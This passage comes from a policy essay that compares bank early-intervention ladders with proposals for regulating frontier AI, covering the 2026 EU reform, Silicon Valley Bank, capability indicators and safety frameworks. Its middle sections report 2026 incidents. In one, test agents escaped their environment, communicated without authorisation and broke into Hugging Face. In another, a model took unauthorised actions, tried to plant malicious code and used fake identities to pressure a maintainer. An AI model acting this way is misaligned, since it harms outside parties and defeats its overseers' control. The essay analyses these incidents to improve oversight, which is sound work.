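The lawsuits lasted much longer than the administration. In *Corneli v ECB* (2022), a minority shareholder persuaded the General Court of the European Union to annul the ECB's decision because it had the wrong legal basis in Italian law. Bion reports in *EU Court of Justice refers a case concerning ECB's takeover* that the EU's highest court rejected that argument in July 2025 and sent the case back to the General Court. A supervisor deciding whether to appoint an administrator might reasonably see six years of litigation as a reason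 to choose a milder measure.

Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, had been struggling with bad property loans for years. In June 2017 depositors withdrew money faster than it could raise cash. The ECB declared on June 6 that the bank was failing or likely to fail, because it would soon be unable to pay its debts. By the next morning the authorities had sold it to Santander.

By that stage, early intervention could do little to help. Supervisors told the EBA that the measures in Article 27 were unlikely to improve a bank's capital or liquidity immediately, and a shareholders' meeting or a new business strategy would not have raised cash in time to repay depositors. Supervisors would have needed to use the measures while Popular still had time to sell assets or find a buyer, and even then they might not have saved it. Still, the early intervention assessments that the European Court of Auditors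 saw all concerned capital rather than liquidity. The auditors collected their evidence before Popular failed and did not examine its case.

### The 2026 reform

The EU rewrote its early intervention rules in March 2026. Supervisors had seldom used the measures because the triggers were uncertain and powers overlapped, according to the preamble to the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2014/59/EU* (2026).

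The new text requires supervisors to "consider without undue delay and, if appropriate, apply" the measures, whereas the old one required them to have the measures available. In the main case, two conditions must hold. The bank must be breaching its requirements or likely to do so within 12 months, or the supervisor's review must have found that its risk management, capital or liquidity is inadequate. The bank must also have failed to take the remedies the supervisor demanded, or the supervisor must think that ordinary remedies would be insufficient, in which case it doesn't have to try them first.

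The new Article 27 drops the 1.5-point example and the measures that duplicate ordinary powers. The dropped measures include the two that supervisors used most, the programme for fixing problems and the change of strategy, which accounted for 27 of the 41 uses in the EBA's survey. Supervisors can still impose much the same things under the older law, so recorded early interventions could become even rarer without supervisors becoming more lenient.

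A supervisor can now replace managers or appoint administrators under the same conditions as the other measures, so it can go straight to either step if that is proportionate. It can also require a plan for voluntarily winding down the bank. It must set a deadline for each measure and evaluate the results as soon as the deadline passes.

The most useful change may be that the supervisor must now warn the resolution authority, the agency that handles failing banks, as early as possible if there is a material risk that a bank will fail. It must also explain which measures might prevent the failure and how long they would take. The supervisor already had to tell the resolution authority when a bank met the conditions for early intervention. The resolution authority can start looking for a buyer even if the supervisor has not intervened.

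As of late 2026, most of this has yet to take effect. National governments still have to write the directive into their own laws. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that a companion regulation, which applies directly in the banking union, entered into force on May 10, 2026, but that most of it applies only from May 11, 2028. The EBA has two years from the directive's entry into force to issue new guidelines on the conditions.

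### Giving discretion a deadline

The reform makes it easier for supervisors to act and somewhat harder for them to avoid acting, but "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline, and the supervisor still decides what is appropriate. In Agence Europe's 2018 account of the audit, *ECB's crisis management mechanism works but could be better, says auditor*, one auditor suggested clear thresholds, each with a predetermined scale of actions. That would move the ECB some way towards the American model.

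A ladder could keep the EU's broad triggers at its early rungs and require the regulator to make a decision, but not necessarily to impose a restriction. When a firm met a trigger, the regulator might have 30 days to impose a measure or give a second authority written reasons for not doing so. If the trigger was still met three months later, the regulator would have to decide again and explain what had happened to the promised capital or the planned merger. Auditors would need a legal right to read the full files, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the trigger was a false positive or the regulator was making an excuse for not acting.

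## Checking the pace: gradual decline and sudden failure

A 30-day deadline for deciding is useful only if the problem takes more than 30 days to do its damage. All the ladders in the earlier sections depend on a firm declining slowly enough for the regulator to see whether the restrictions on one rung work before the firm reaches the next. Most failing banks do decline that slowly, but Silicon Valley Bank went from the top capital category to closure in March 2023 without entering any of the categories in between. Some of the AI incidents of 2026 took only days.

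### The response-time condition

A restriction can prevent a harm only if:

time from signal to harm > delay in measuring + delay in deciding + time for the restriction to take effect

The signal is the moment the firm's condition crosses the trigger, even if nobody has noticed yet. The right-hand side is the response time.

Suppose a bank's leverage ratio drops below 4 percent, which makes the bank undercapitalized. Its regulator sees the ratio in quarterly reports that arrive 30 days after the quarter ends. The table shows the response time for two of the consequences if the bank and the regulator use all the time they generally have for the capital plan, and raising the money takes another 90 days.

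| Step | Stopping dividends, days | Raising new capital under a plan, days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the quarter to end | 0 to 91 | 0 to 91 |
| Filing the report | 30 | 30 |
| Submitting and approving the plan | None | 105 |
| Carrying it out | None | 90 |
| Response time | 30 to 121 | 225 to 316 |

The median failed bank in GAO's 2011 study had 107 days. That would usually be enough time for the ban on dividends to take effect, but the new capital would arrive months too late.

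The condition also limits how close together the rungs can be. The next leverage threshold is 3 percent, and a bank that loses one percentage point a quarter gets there in 91 days, before its regulator has to rule on the plan. At that rate, the two rungs would need to be about 2.5 points apart to leave 225 days between them. A designer who doesn't want such wide gaps can use restrictions that apply automatically, as Congress did with dividends. Because banks record losses late, some of the available time has usually passed before the reported ratio crosses a threshold.

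### Most failing banks decline for years

The best evidence on pace comes from *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which uses the balance sheets of about 37,000 US banks, more than 5,000 of which failed. The data cover national banks from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024, but not thrifts.

Economists have long disagreed about why banks fail. Some think losses make banks insolvent, and a run by depositors only determines when they fail. Others think a run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. If runs struck healthy banks at random, nobody could predict failures from banks' accounts, and a ladder would have no warning signs to trigger intervention.

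Correia and colleagues found that bank failures are highly predictable. Failing banks typically grew fast first, and their assets rose by 34 percent after inflation between ten and three years before failure. In the modern data, bad loans then rose by about 10 percentage points over the last five years, and the ratio of equity to assets fell by 8 points. The banks also relied increasingly on expensive funding such as time deposits, which together with wholesale borrowing rose by 18 percent of assets over the decade.

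Much of the predictive power comes from two measures, profit as a share of assets and the share of this expensive funding. A modern bank in the worst 5 percent on both had a 27 percent chance of failing within three years, compared with about 1 percent for the average bank. Correia and colleagues also tested a fuller model that added growth, the bank's age and the state of the economy, using only data available at the time of each forecast. It rated a failing bank riskier than a surviving one about 95 percent of the time one year ahead and about 80 percent of the time five years ahead.

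Failures that involved large withdrawals were almost as easy to predict as the others, and they have become less common. Before deposit insurance, deposits fell by an average of 13 percent between a failing bank's last report and its closure, but in recent decades they have fallen by only 2 percent.

Even a warning that comes well in advance can be imprecise. According to the study, a forecaster who accepted false alarms at 10 percent of the surviving banks would have caught 92 percent of modern failures a year ahead. In a group of 10,000 banks, about 34 fail in an average year. The forecaster would catch 31 of them but also flag almost 1,000 banks that would survive. Forecasts like these can help regulators decide which banks to examine first, but they are far too imprecise to justify closing banks.

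These figures may overstate how much time regulators have, because an average can decline smoothly even when individual banks fail suddenly. If ten banks each lost 8 points of capital overnight, on dates spread over several years, their average would fall gradually. The predictions made several years ahead suggest that this isn't the main explanation for the gradual decline, but some of the banks in the 2011 audits did drop several rungs at once.

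The other reason is that the study counts the years until a bank closes, and supervisors usually decide when that happens. As Correia and colleagues point out, a slow supervisor makes failures look more predictable. The insurer's loss begins when the bank's capital runs out, which may be long before the bank closes. So the time from signal to harm, which is what matters for the condition, is shorter than the time from signal to failure.

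### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as start-ups deposited the money they had raised, and the bank put much of it into long-term bonds. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so most of its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

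When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. By the end of the year, the bank had about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, and about $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital, so it still counted as well capitalized, and section 38 required nothing of it.

On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. On Thursday its customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits. Over a ten-hour day, that would be more than $4 billion an hour. Customers had asked to withdraw another $100 billion by Friday morning, when California's bank regulator closed the bank.

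No regulator could have moved this bank through the ladder's steps between Wednesday and Friday. If the signal is the start of the run, the condition fails by a huge margin, and faster paperwork would not have helped much.

But the weakness behind the run had been growing for well over a year. Examiners issued formal findings about the bank's liquidity planning in November 2021, about sixteen months before it failed. When the bank closed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own work and concluded that its supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and did not do enough about the ones they identified.

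Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, also blamed a shift in supervisory policy that had lowered standards. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the specialist blog bankregblog, called these conclusions the most interesting in the review and also the most nebulous. It is hard to prove that a change in attitude delayed a particular decision. Still, the open findings show that the supervisors did not simply lack warning.

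Only the last stage of the failure was sudden, but the whole failure looked sudden because the legal measure of capital left out the losses. Sixteen months would have been enough for even the slower response in the table. A regulator could have made the bank hold more cash or shorter-term bonds while its customers were still calm.

Counting unrecorded losses would not have singled out Silicon Valley Bank, since Jiang and colleagues found about 500 banks with proportionally larger ones. The two main predictors from *Failing Banks* would not have singled it out for most of 2022 either, because it was profitable and had few time deposits. Its growth and its uninsured depositors were better warnings. A regulator could have known that the bank was fragile, but would have had to restrict it without knowing whether or when a run would come.

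### How fast AI capability moves

Some measures of AI capability change much faster than a bank's capital usually does. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test whose environments humans can solve. When it launched in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

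Even on the standard setup, the best score rose by about 70 points in eight months. A regulator who tested models twice a year could have found almost no ability in one round and a great deal in the next.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows steadier progress. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one and ahead of the trend (Epoch AI, 2026, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*). Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate, which is a noticeable jump but much smaller than one from 1 percent to 100.

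Both pictures can be accurate, because a test with tasks of similar difficulty turns steady progress into a sudden rise in scores. Suppose a model's ability increases by 14 points a year on a made-up scale, starting 4.6 points below the difficulty of the tasks, and its expected score on the test is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

| Month | Ability minus difficulty | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
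| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 2 | −2.3 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 8 | 4.7 | 99% |

The model goes from failing almost everything to passing almost everything in eight months, although its ability never starts improving faster. A regulator that tested every three months would see it score 25 percent in month 3 and 92 percent in month 6. If the ladder had a trigger at 50 percent, the regulator would first find it met in month 6, when the test could measure little further improvement.

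This may not be the whole explanation for ARC-AGI-3. The gap between Astra's two scores shows that test setup matters a lot, and Epoch's index suggests that progress has sped up somewhat. But a steep curve on one benchmark is weak evidence that models have suddenly become more dangerous. A smooth index is weak evidence against it too, since an average of many skills can climb steadily while one dangerous skill rises sharply.

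### When capability turns into harm

A rise in a model's capability resembles Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses more than the run on the bank. It makes harm possible, but whether harm occurs also depends on how people use the model and which safeguards are in place. Incidents during cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 give some idea of the timing.

In July, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert comes from Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). An agent here is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself.

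| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission; staff notice cases of this in late May | 46 before |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue | 14 before |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, then repairs the affected system and restarts the tests | 6 before |
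| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | 3 before |
| July 11 | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| July 19 | Another alert starts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 8 after |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 9 after |

On July 9, agents had already entered an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, so the first harm to outsiders came slightly earlier than the table suggests.

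Counting from late May, OpenAI had more than six weeks to act. Stopping a test takes very little time, but the company spent those weeks deciding what to do. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating with each other, although another team had seen signs of it. Bank examiners' early findings often had similarly little effect on decisions.

OpenAI had about three days to respond, counting from July 8, when the agents got out again after the repairs. The whole episode could easily have fallen between two weekly safety meetings. Once agents found a way into Hugging Face, others joined quickly. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 700 agents that eventually took part. Hundreds of them were using one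 agent's discovery within hours. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible about a week after the attack peaked.

The early warnings look clearer in hindsight, as they did for the failed banks. Staff who had seen dozens of harmless alerts might reasonably have let the test run after the June 27 alert, even though that alert looks decisive now. The stronger evidence for a gradual build-up comes from training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident and found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems and unauthorized communication between agents had both increased as training went on. OpenAI did not measure this increase until after the break-in.

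OpenAI's later tests also show why the pace of capability and the pace of harm need to be tracked separately. Running the models with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public product could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test by a factor of more than 100. A capability score would not have reflected most of that difference. The main model was also never meant for release, so a rung that applied only to products would not have covered it.

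The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a different problem. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

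This activity lasted from July 25 to July 28. On the last day, AISI's staff began reviewing it within minutes of a security alert and stopped every run within about an hour. But nobody had noticed the activity for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so the response came too late to meet the condition. AISI found no resulting harm, largely thanks to vigilant people outside the institute.

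Anthropic also found, after the fact, four incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access but was mistakenly connected to the open internet. To check for more, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. A search like that can help show how often something happens, but it can't stop an incident in progress.

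All these cases come from cybersecurity tests with weakened safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how fast other harms would develop. They do suggest that the last stage can be too fast for a regulator that takes weeks to act. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, the new rule easily meets the condition, though OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident.

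OpenAI had monitoring of this kind before July but hadn't turned it on for these tests. An outside inspector could have found this slow-moving weakness in the spring. A regulator who needs 30 days to decide could still have required monitoring before the tests began, and left stopping a bad run to people and software that can act within minutes.

Some restrictions may come too late even if an early signal triggers them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and a regulator can't get the copies back. If publication could lead to harm, the regulator has to restrict it beforehand, even if the model has not yet caused any harm.

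## Choosing indicators for AI: what could move early enough

To prevent a dangerous release, a regulator needs a measure that changes before anyone gets hurt. Bank capital is an awkward model because it is a buffer that shrinks as a bank gets into trouble, whereas AI capability is a hazard that grows as a developer succeeds.

A bank gets off its ladder by raising capital. An AI developer will rarely make a model less capable, so in practice it has to get off by strengthening its safeguards. Capability alone would also be a poor trigger, because a strong model behind good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that is easy to steal. An AI ladder therefore needs to measure the hazard and the safeguards separately, and it should respond to the gap between them.

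### Measuring the gap

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes measures of this kind. It uses key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test, as proxies for the hazard, and key control indicators, such as how hard the model would be to steal, as proxies for the safeguards. When a risk indicator crosses a threshold, the developer must bring the control indicator up to a matching threshold or pause development. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on a set of hacking tasks needs a specified level of security to keep the annual chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent.

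The table applies the idea to four made-up models. It grades capability and safeguards from 0 to 4, and each capability level requires safeguards of the same level.

| Model | Capability | Safeguards in place | Shortfall | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | None | No restriction |
| B | 3 | 3 | None | No restriction |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 level | First rung |
| D | 3 | 1 | 2 levels | Second rung |

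Model B is more capable than Model C but faces no restriction, because its safeguards are adequate. It would still do more damage than Model A if its safeguards suddenly failed, which is a good reason to test Model B more often even when it has no shortfall. The levels are only an ordering, so a shortfall of two levels isn't twice as dangerous as a shortfall of one.

Someone has to decide which safeguards are enough for each capability level, and that depends on how much risk is acceptable. Other industries define acceptable risk numerically. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and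 one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

In principle, an AI ladder could use estimated risk as its trigger. Koessler and colleagues advise against relying on risk estimates yet because they are too unreliable, and a developer would have a reason to produce low ones. They suggest using an acceptable level of risk to help choose capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on capability.

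Campos and colleagues suggest having experts estimate which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then form a test. A score on it would be more closely tied to real-world harm than a score on an ordinary benchmark, although it would still depend on the experts' guesses.

### The candidates, from earliest to latest

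The table lists eight possible indicators, roughly in the order they would move as a developer builds and uses a new model. Exceptions are possible. A security weakness, for example, can appear at any stage.

| Indicator | Who measures it | How often | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Before and during each training run | Gains from better methods or from more computing during use |
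| Capability forecasts | The developer or outside forecasters | Before each large training run | Abilities that depart from the trend |
| Capability evaluations | The developer, government institutes and contractors | Usually during training, before release and afterwards | What the safeguards would prevent |
| Extent of internal use | The developer, from its own records | Continuously, with periodic reports | Whether the model is behaving badly |
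| Safeguard tests | The developer's staff and outside testers | Before release and after major changes | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Security findings | Security staff and auditors | Continuously, and at each audit | Intrusions that nobody has noticed |
| Near misses | Monitoring tools and the staff who read their alerts | As they occur | Events that nobody was monitoring |
| Actual harm | Victims, the developer and public authorities | Afterwards | Harm that nobody has traced to AI |

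**Training compute** is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The developer has to plan it, so a regulator can know it before the model exists. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed the same figure for US law, combined with a test of the developer's AI revenue or research spending. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) prefers 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of annual spending on training.

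Training compute is a poor indicator of what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing time on each question, and a smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a bill that California's governor vetoed later that month.

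They also point out that compute is hard to define, since a regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. They would rather decide which companies to regulate by their total spending on research or computing. That seems sensible for deciding whom a ladder should cover, but a regulator can't use it to decide which rung a developer belongs on.

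**Capability forecasts** can give earlier warning if the forecaster uses the right scale. Scores on the made-up test in the previous section rose from 1 percent to 9 percent in two months. Extending the raw scores in a straight line predicts that the model will reach 50 percent around month 12. Converting the scores to the underlying ability scale first, with the formula given there, predicts month 4, which is correct. Someone relying on the raw scores would expect eight more months than they had.

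Campos and colleagues want developers to use scaling laws, equations that relate training compute to performance, to predict which thresholds a new model will cross. Developers could then build the safeguards before training ends. Campos and colleagues still want developers to test the finished model, since it may perform better or worse than predicted.

Capability evaluations are the best candidate for the main trigger because they measure the danger much more directly. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter and capability to decide when a developer needs more safeguards. A regulator has to repeat the evaluations after release because better tools and more computing time can make an existing model more capable.

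**Internal use** gives warning even without agreement on how dangerous a model is. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026, would have developers report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and report major changes within four business days of discovering them. The measures include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a human examines.

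Suppose a lab's models produce 10,000 pieces of work a month and staff check 1,000 of them. If output rises to 40,000 and staff still check 1,000, the checked share falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. More errors are then likely to get through, though the drop doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong.

ARI would not let the government penalize a developer merely for a truthful disclosure. Banks have no such protection, so some delay reporting losses to avoid a lower rung. But if a regulator used ARI's figures to impose automatic restrictions, developers would have the same reason to distort them. The figures may work better as a trigger for an inspection.

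Safeguard tests and security findings measure the other side of the gap, the strength of the protections. A developer might measure how often testers can get a model to answer a forbidden request, or count how often users succeed each month. For theft, Campos and colleagues suggest using security levels based on how capable a thief the defences could stop, with an outside auditor to confirm them. These measures can worsen overnight if someone finds a new way around a safeguard, even though the model hasn't changed.

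**Near misses** are events that could have caused harm but didn't. They can come early, as when an OpenAI agent reached the internet without permission 46 days before other agents broke into Hugging Face. But a count of near misses is hard to interpret, because a developer that improves its monitoring will find more of them. Restricting a developer whenever the count rises would punish good monitoring, so a regulator should look at how serious the events were and whether the developer fixed their causes.

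Actual harm is the clearest evidence, but it comes too late for early intervention, which is the best reason to have a first rung. It can still show that the earlier triggers were too lenient. Campos and colleagues suggest using real cyber incidents after release in this way, in case the original risk estimates were too optimistic.

### The thresholds developers already use

Most large developers have published frameworks that resemble ladders. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of twelve such frameworks had capability thresholds in December 2025, and eight had conditions for halting development. The most common subjects were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

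The table compares some of the thresholds for biological and related weapons that METR collected.

| Developer and threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the work without human intervention |
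| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft, High | People with a general scientific education, or experts | Develop a known threat, or for experts a new one |
| Microsoft, Critical | People with little skill, or experts | Develop a known threat much more easily, or for experts a highly dangerous new one |

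These thresholds share the main idea that a model becomes more dangerous as it helps less skilled people or enables worse weapons. They are much vaguer than a leverage ratio of 4 percent, so two competent evaluators could disagree about whether help is "meaningful" or harm "severe". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is immature. The xAI and Magic frameworks rely more on benchmark scores, which are easier to check but may have less to do with real danger.

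The baseline for measuring a model's effect also matters. OpenAI's High threshold measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's measures it against a world without generative AI. Suppose each of three successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 5 percentage points over the one before. The third model then adds 15 points over a fixed baseline but only 5 over its predecessor. If gains continued at that pace, a threshold of 10 points over the previous model would never trip, however dangerous the models became. A ladder should therefore fix its baseline at a past date.

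Developers have also changed their frameworks since METR's comparison, sometimes substantially. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, replacing earlier commitments to pause in some circumstances with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July and includes procedures for outside review of the reports. Google DeepMind (2025) had sharpened the definitions of its critical thresholds before the comparison, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

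OpenAI's top cyber threshold shows how a trigger can work when the evidence is incomplete. After rating earlier models High, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a newer one. Under that standard, failing to rule out the danger is enough to trigger action. The old accounting rule for banks worked the opposite way, letting them leave a loss off the books until it was probable.

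A trigger is still of limited use if nobody has decided what follows. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before highly capable models are deployed and, at the Critical level, during development as well. But according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

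The safeguard side is often even weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 25 percent for matching its security measures to its risk thresholds. The developer had promised "rigorous" security for models with frontier capabilities but had not defined the term. It already scored risk out of 64 before and after safeguards, so it could fairly easily have set a maximum for the score after safeguards.

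The law leaves much of the choice of indicators to developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This rule would be useful for a ladder because the regulator would always have another rung ready before a model reached it.

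Proposals for stricter law have not settled the measurements either. OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation in 2026, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan gives much more detail on pre-empting state law than on threshold definitions or methods of measurement.

### Mehta's safety buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the most developed attempt to adapt bank regulation to AI. "Macro-prudential" rules try to control risks that build up across a whole industry rather than within one firm. Mehta's proposal covers models that developers use internally. It combines a system for reporting dangerous findings to government with three measures that determine how tightly a developer must control each model.

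The first measure estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach, so it scores close to zero. Mehta would set a minimum reach value for models above a certain capability level, so that nobody treats a sealed frontier model as harmless.

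The second measure is weighted red-team hours. A red team is a group of testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Mehta multiplies each group's hours by a weight for independence and another for access, then adds the results. The third measure is a robustness score from 0 to 1 that reflects how consistently the model behaves safely under attack, in unfamiliar conditions and on long tasks.

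Mehta's worked example is an internal research agent called Model X, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. All the thresholds are illustrative. The agent's autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to a system that feeds into the company's products, so its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The central estimate is

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

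The regulator uses the upper end of both ranges instead:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it only because of the uncertainty. Mehta deliberately penalizes secrecy this way, since a developer that discloses less gets a wider range and a higher score. In this example the uncertainty about reach matters most. With reach at 0.25 and autonomy at its central estimate, the result would be 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is enough for the strictest tier. With reach at its central estimate and autonomy at the top of its range, it would be about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold.

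The next table shows the testing that Model X has had.

| Testers | Hours | Independence weight | Access weight | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own red team, full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor, able to retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute, limited access | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The government institute could make up the difference in 1,030 hours with its current access, or in 412 with full access. The developer's own team would need about 1,370 more hours. Mehta would discount testing that repeats old work. Otherwise, a developer could pass by paying its own staff to try the same attacks again.

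Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. Because it fails both tests, the developer must isolate it from most networks and suspend its access to the product system until an independent audit. The developer must also arrange an independent evaluation and can't give the model more users or tools.

One weakness of compute at risk is that it scales autonomy and reach against the rest of the industry. If rival systems became twice as autonomous, Model X's autonomy score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35, assuming a proportional scale. Its compute at risk would halve, even though the model would be as dangerous as before. A fixed scale would avoid this, but it would need occasional revision.

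The same problem affects Mehta's capability surge index, which tracks how fast total compute at risk is rising at the most important labs. If every lab's models became more autonomous at the same time, the scores for autonomy would hardly change. Mehta supplements the index with results from dangerous-capability evaluations and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents, which should catch some of what it misses. When the index rises quickly, the regulator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten controls across the industry.

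#### Slow measures and fast triggers

Mehta sets the ordinary level of control with trailing metrics, which cover a recent period of a few weeks to a few quarters. These are harder to manipulate than a measurement on one known date, but they respond more slowly. Controls can therefore tighten immediately if a dangerous-capability evaluation result crosses a threshold announced in advance.

Averaging over time suits measures such as testing hours or the share of work that humans review, where one unusual week means little. It doesn't suit the discovery that a model can now help build a weapon, because a reassuring result last quarter doesn't make it less worrying.

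Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in several ways. An auditor can check a bank's balance sheet because assets must equal debts plus capital, but no such equation exists for AI capability. No market continuously reprices a lab's safety risk. AI can change within weeks, and no authority could rescue a failing AI system as a central bank can rescue a bank by lending it money. Mehta also considers the objection that the ratios and tiers could give false assurance by making guesses look rigorous, and replies that a pilot should test and calibrate them before anyone treats them as reliable.

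The proposal adapts six parts of Basel III, the international bank standards, including capital buffers, tougher rules for the most important firms and plans for an orderly shutdown. It does not copy the PCA schedule of mandatory actions, and no published proposal for AI appears to have done so yet. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills also borrows from banking but favours supervisors who gather information and escalate at their own discretion. A designer who wants mandatory rungs will have to build them from parts of several proposals.

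### False alarms and missed dangers

Any ladder will make mistakes, whatever indicators it uses. Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models but also flags 10 percent of the others. On average, the test will catch 4 dangerous models, miss 1, and wrongly flag 9.5 others, so only about 30 percent of the models it flags will be dangerous.

The result depends heavily on which models the regulator tests. Suppose those 100 models came from a pool of 1,000, and the regulator had used training compute to exclude 900 small ones, all of them safe. Without that filter, the test would on average still catch 4 dangerous models but would flag 99.5 safe ones. Screening out small models before testing is the best use of a compute threshold, though it works only if few dangerous models fall below the threshold.

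A regulator can also make the test more sensitive or stricter. The table compares made-up options for the same 100 models. The last row assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently.

| Test | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 95%, flags 30% of safe models | 4.75 | 0.25 | 28.5 | 14% |
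| Original: catches 80%, flags 10% | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Strict: catches 50%, flags 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 72% |
| Sensitive test, then the original test on the models it flags | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2.85 | 57% |

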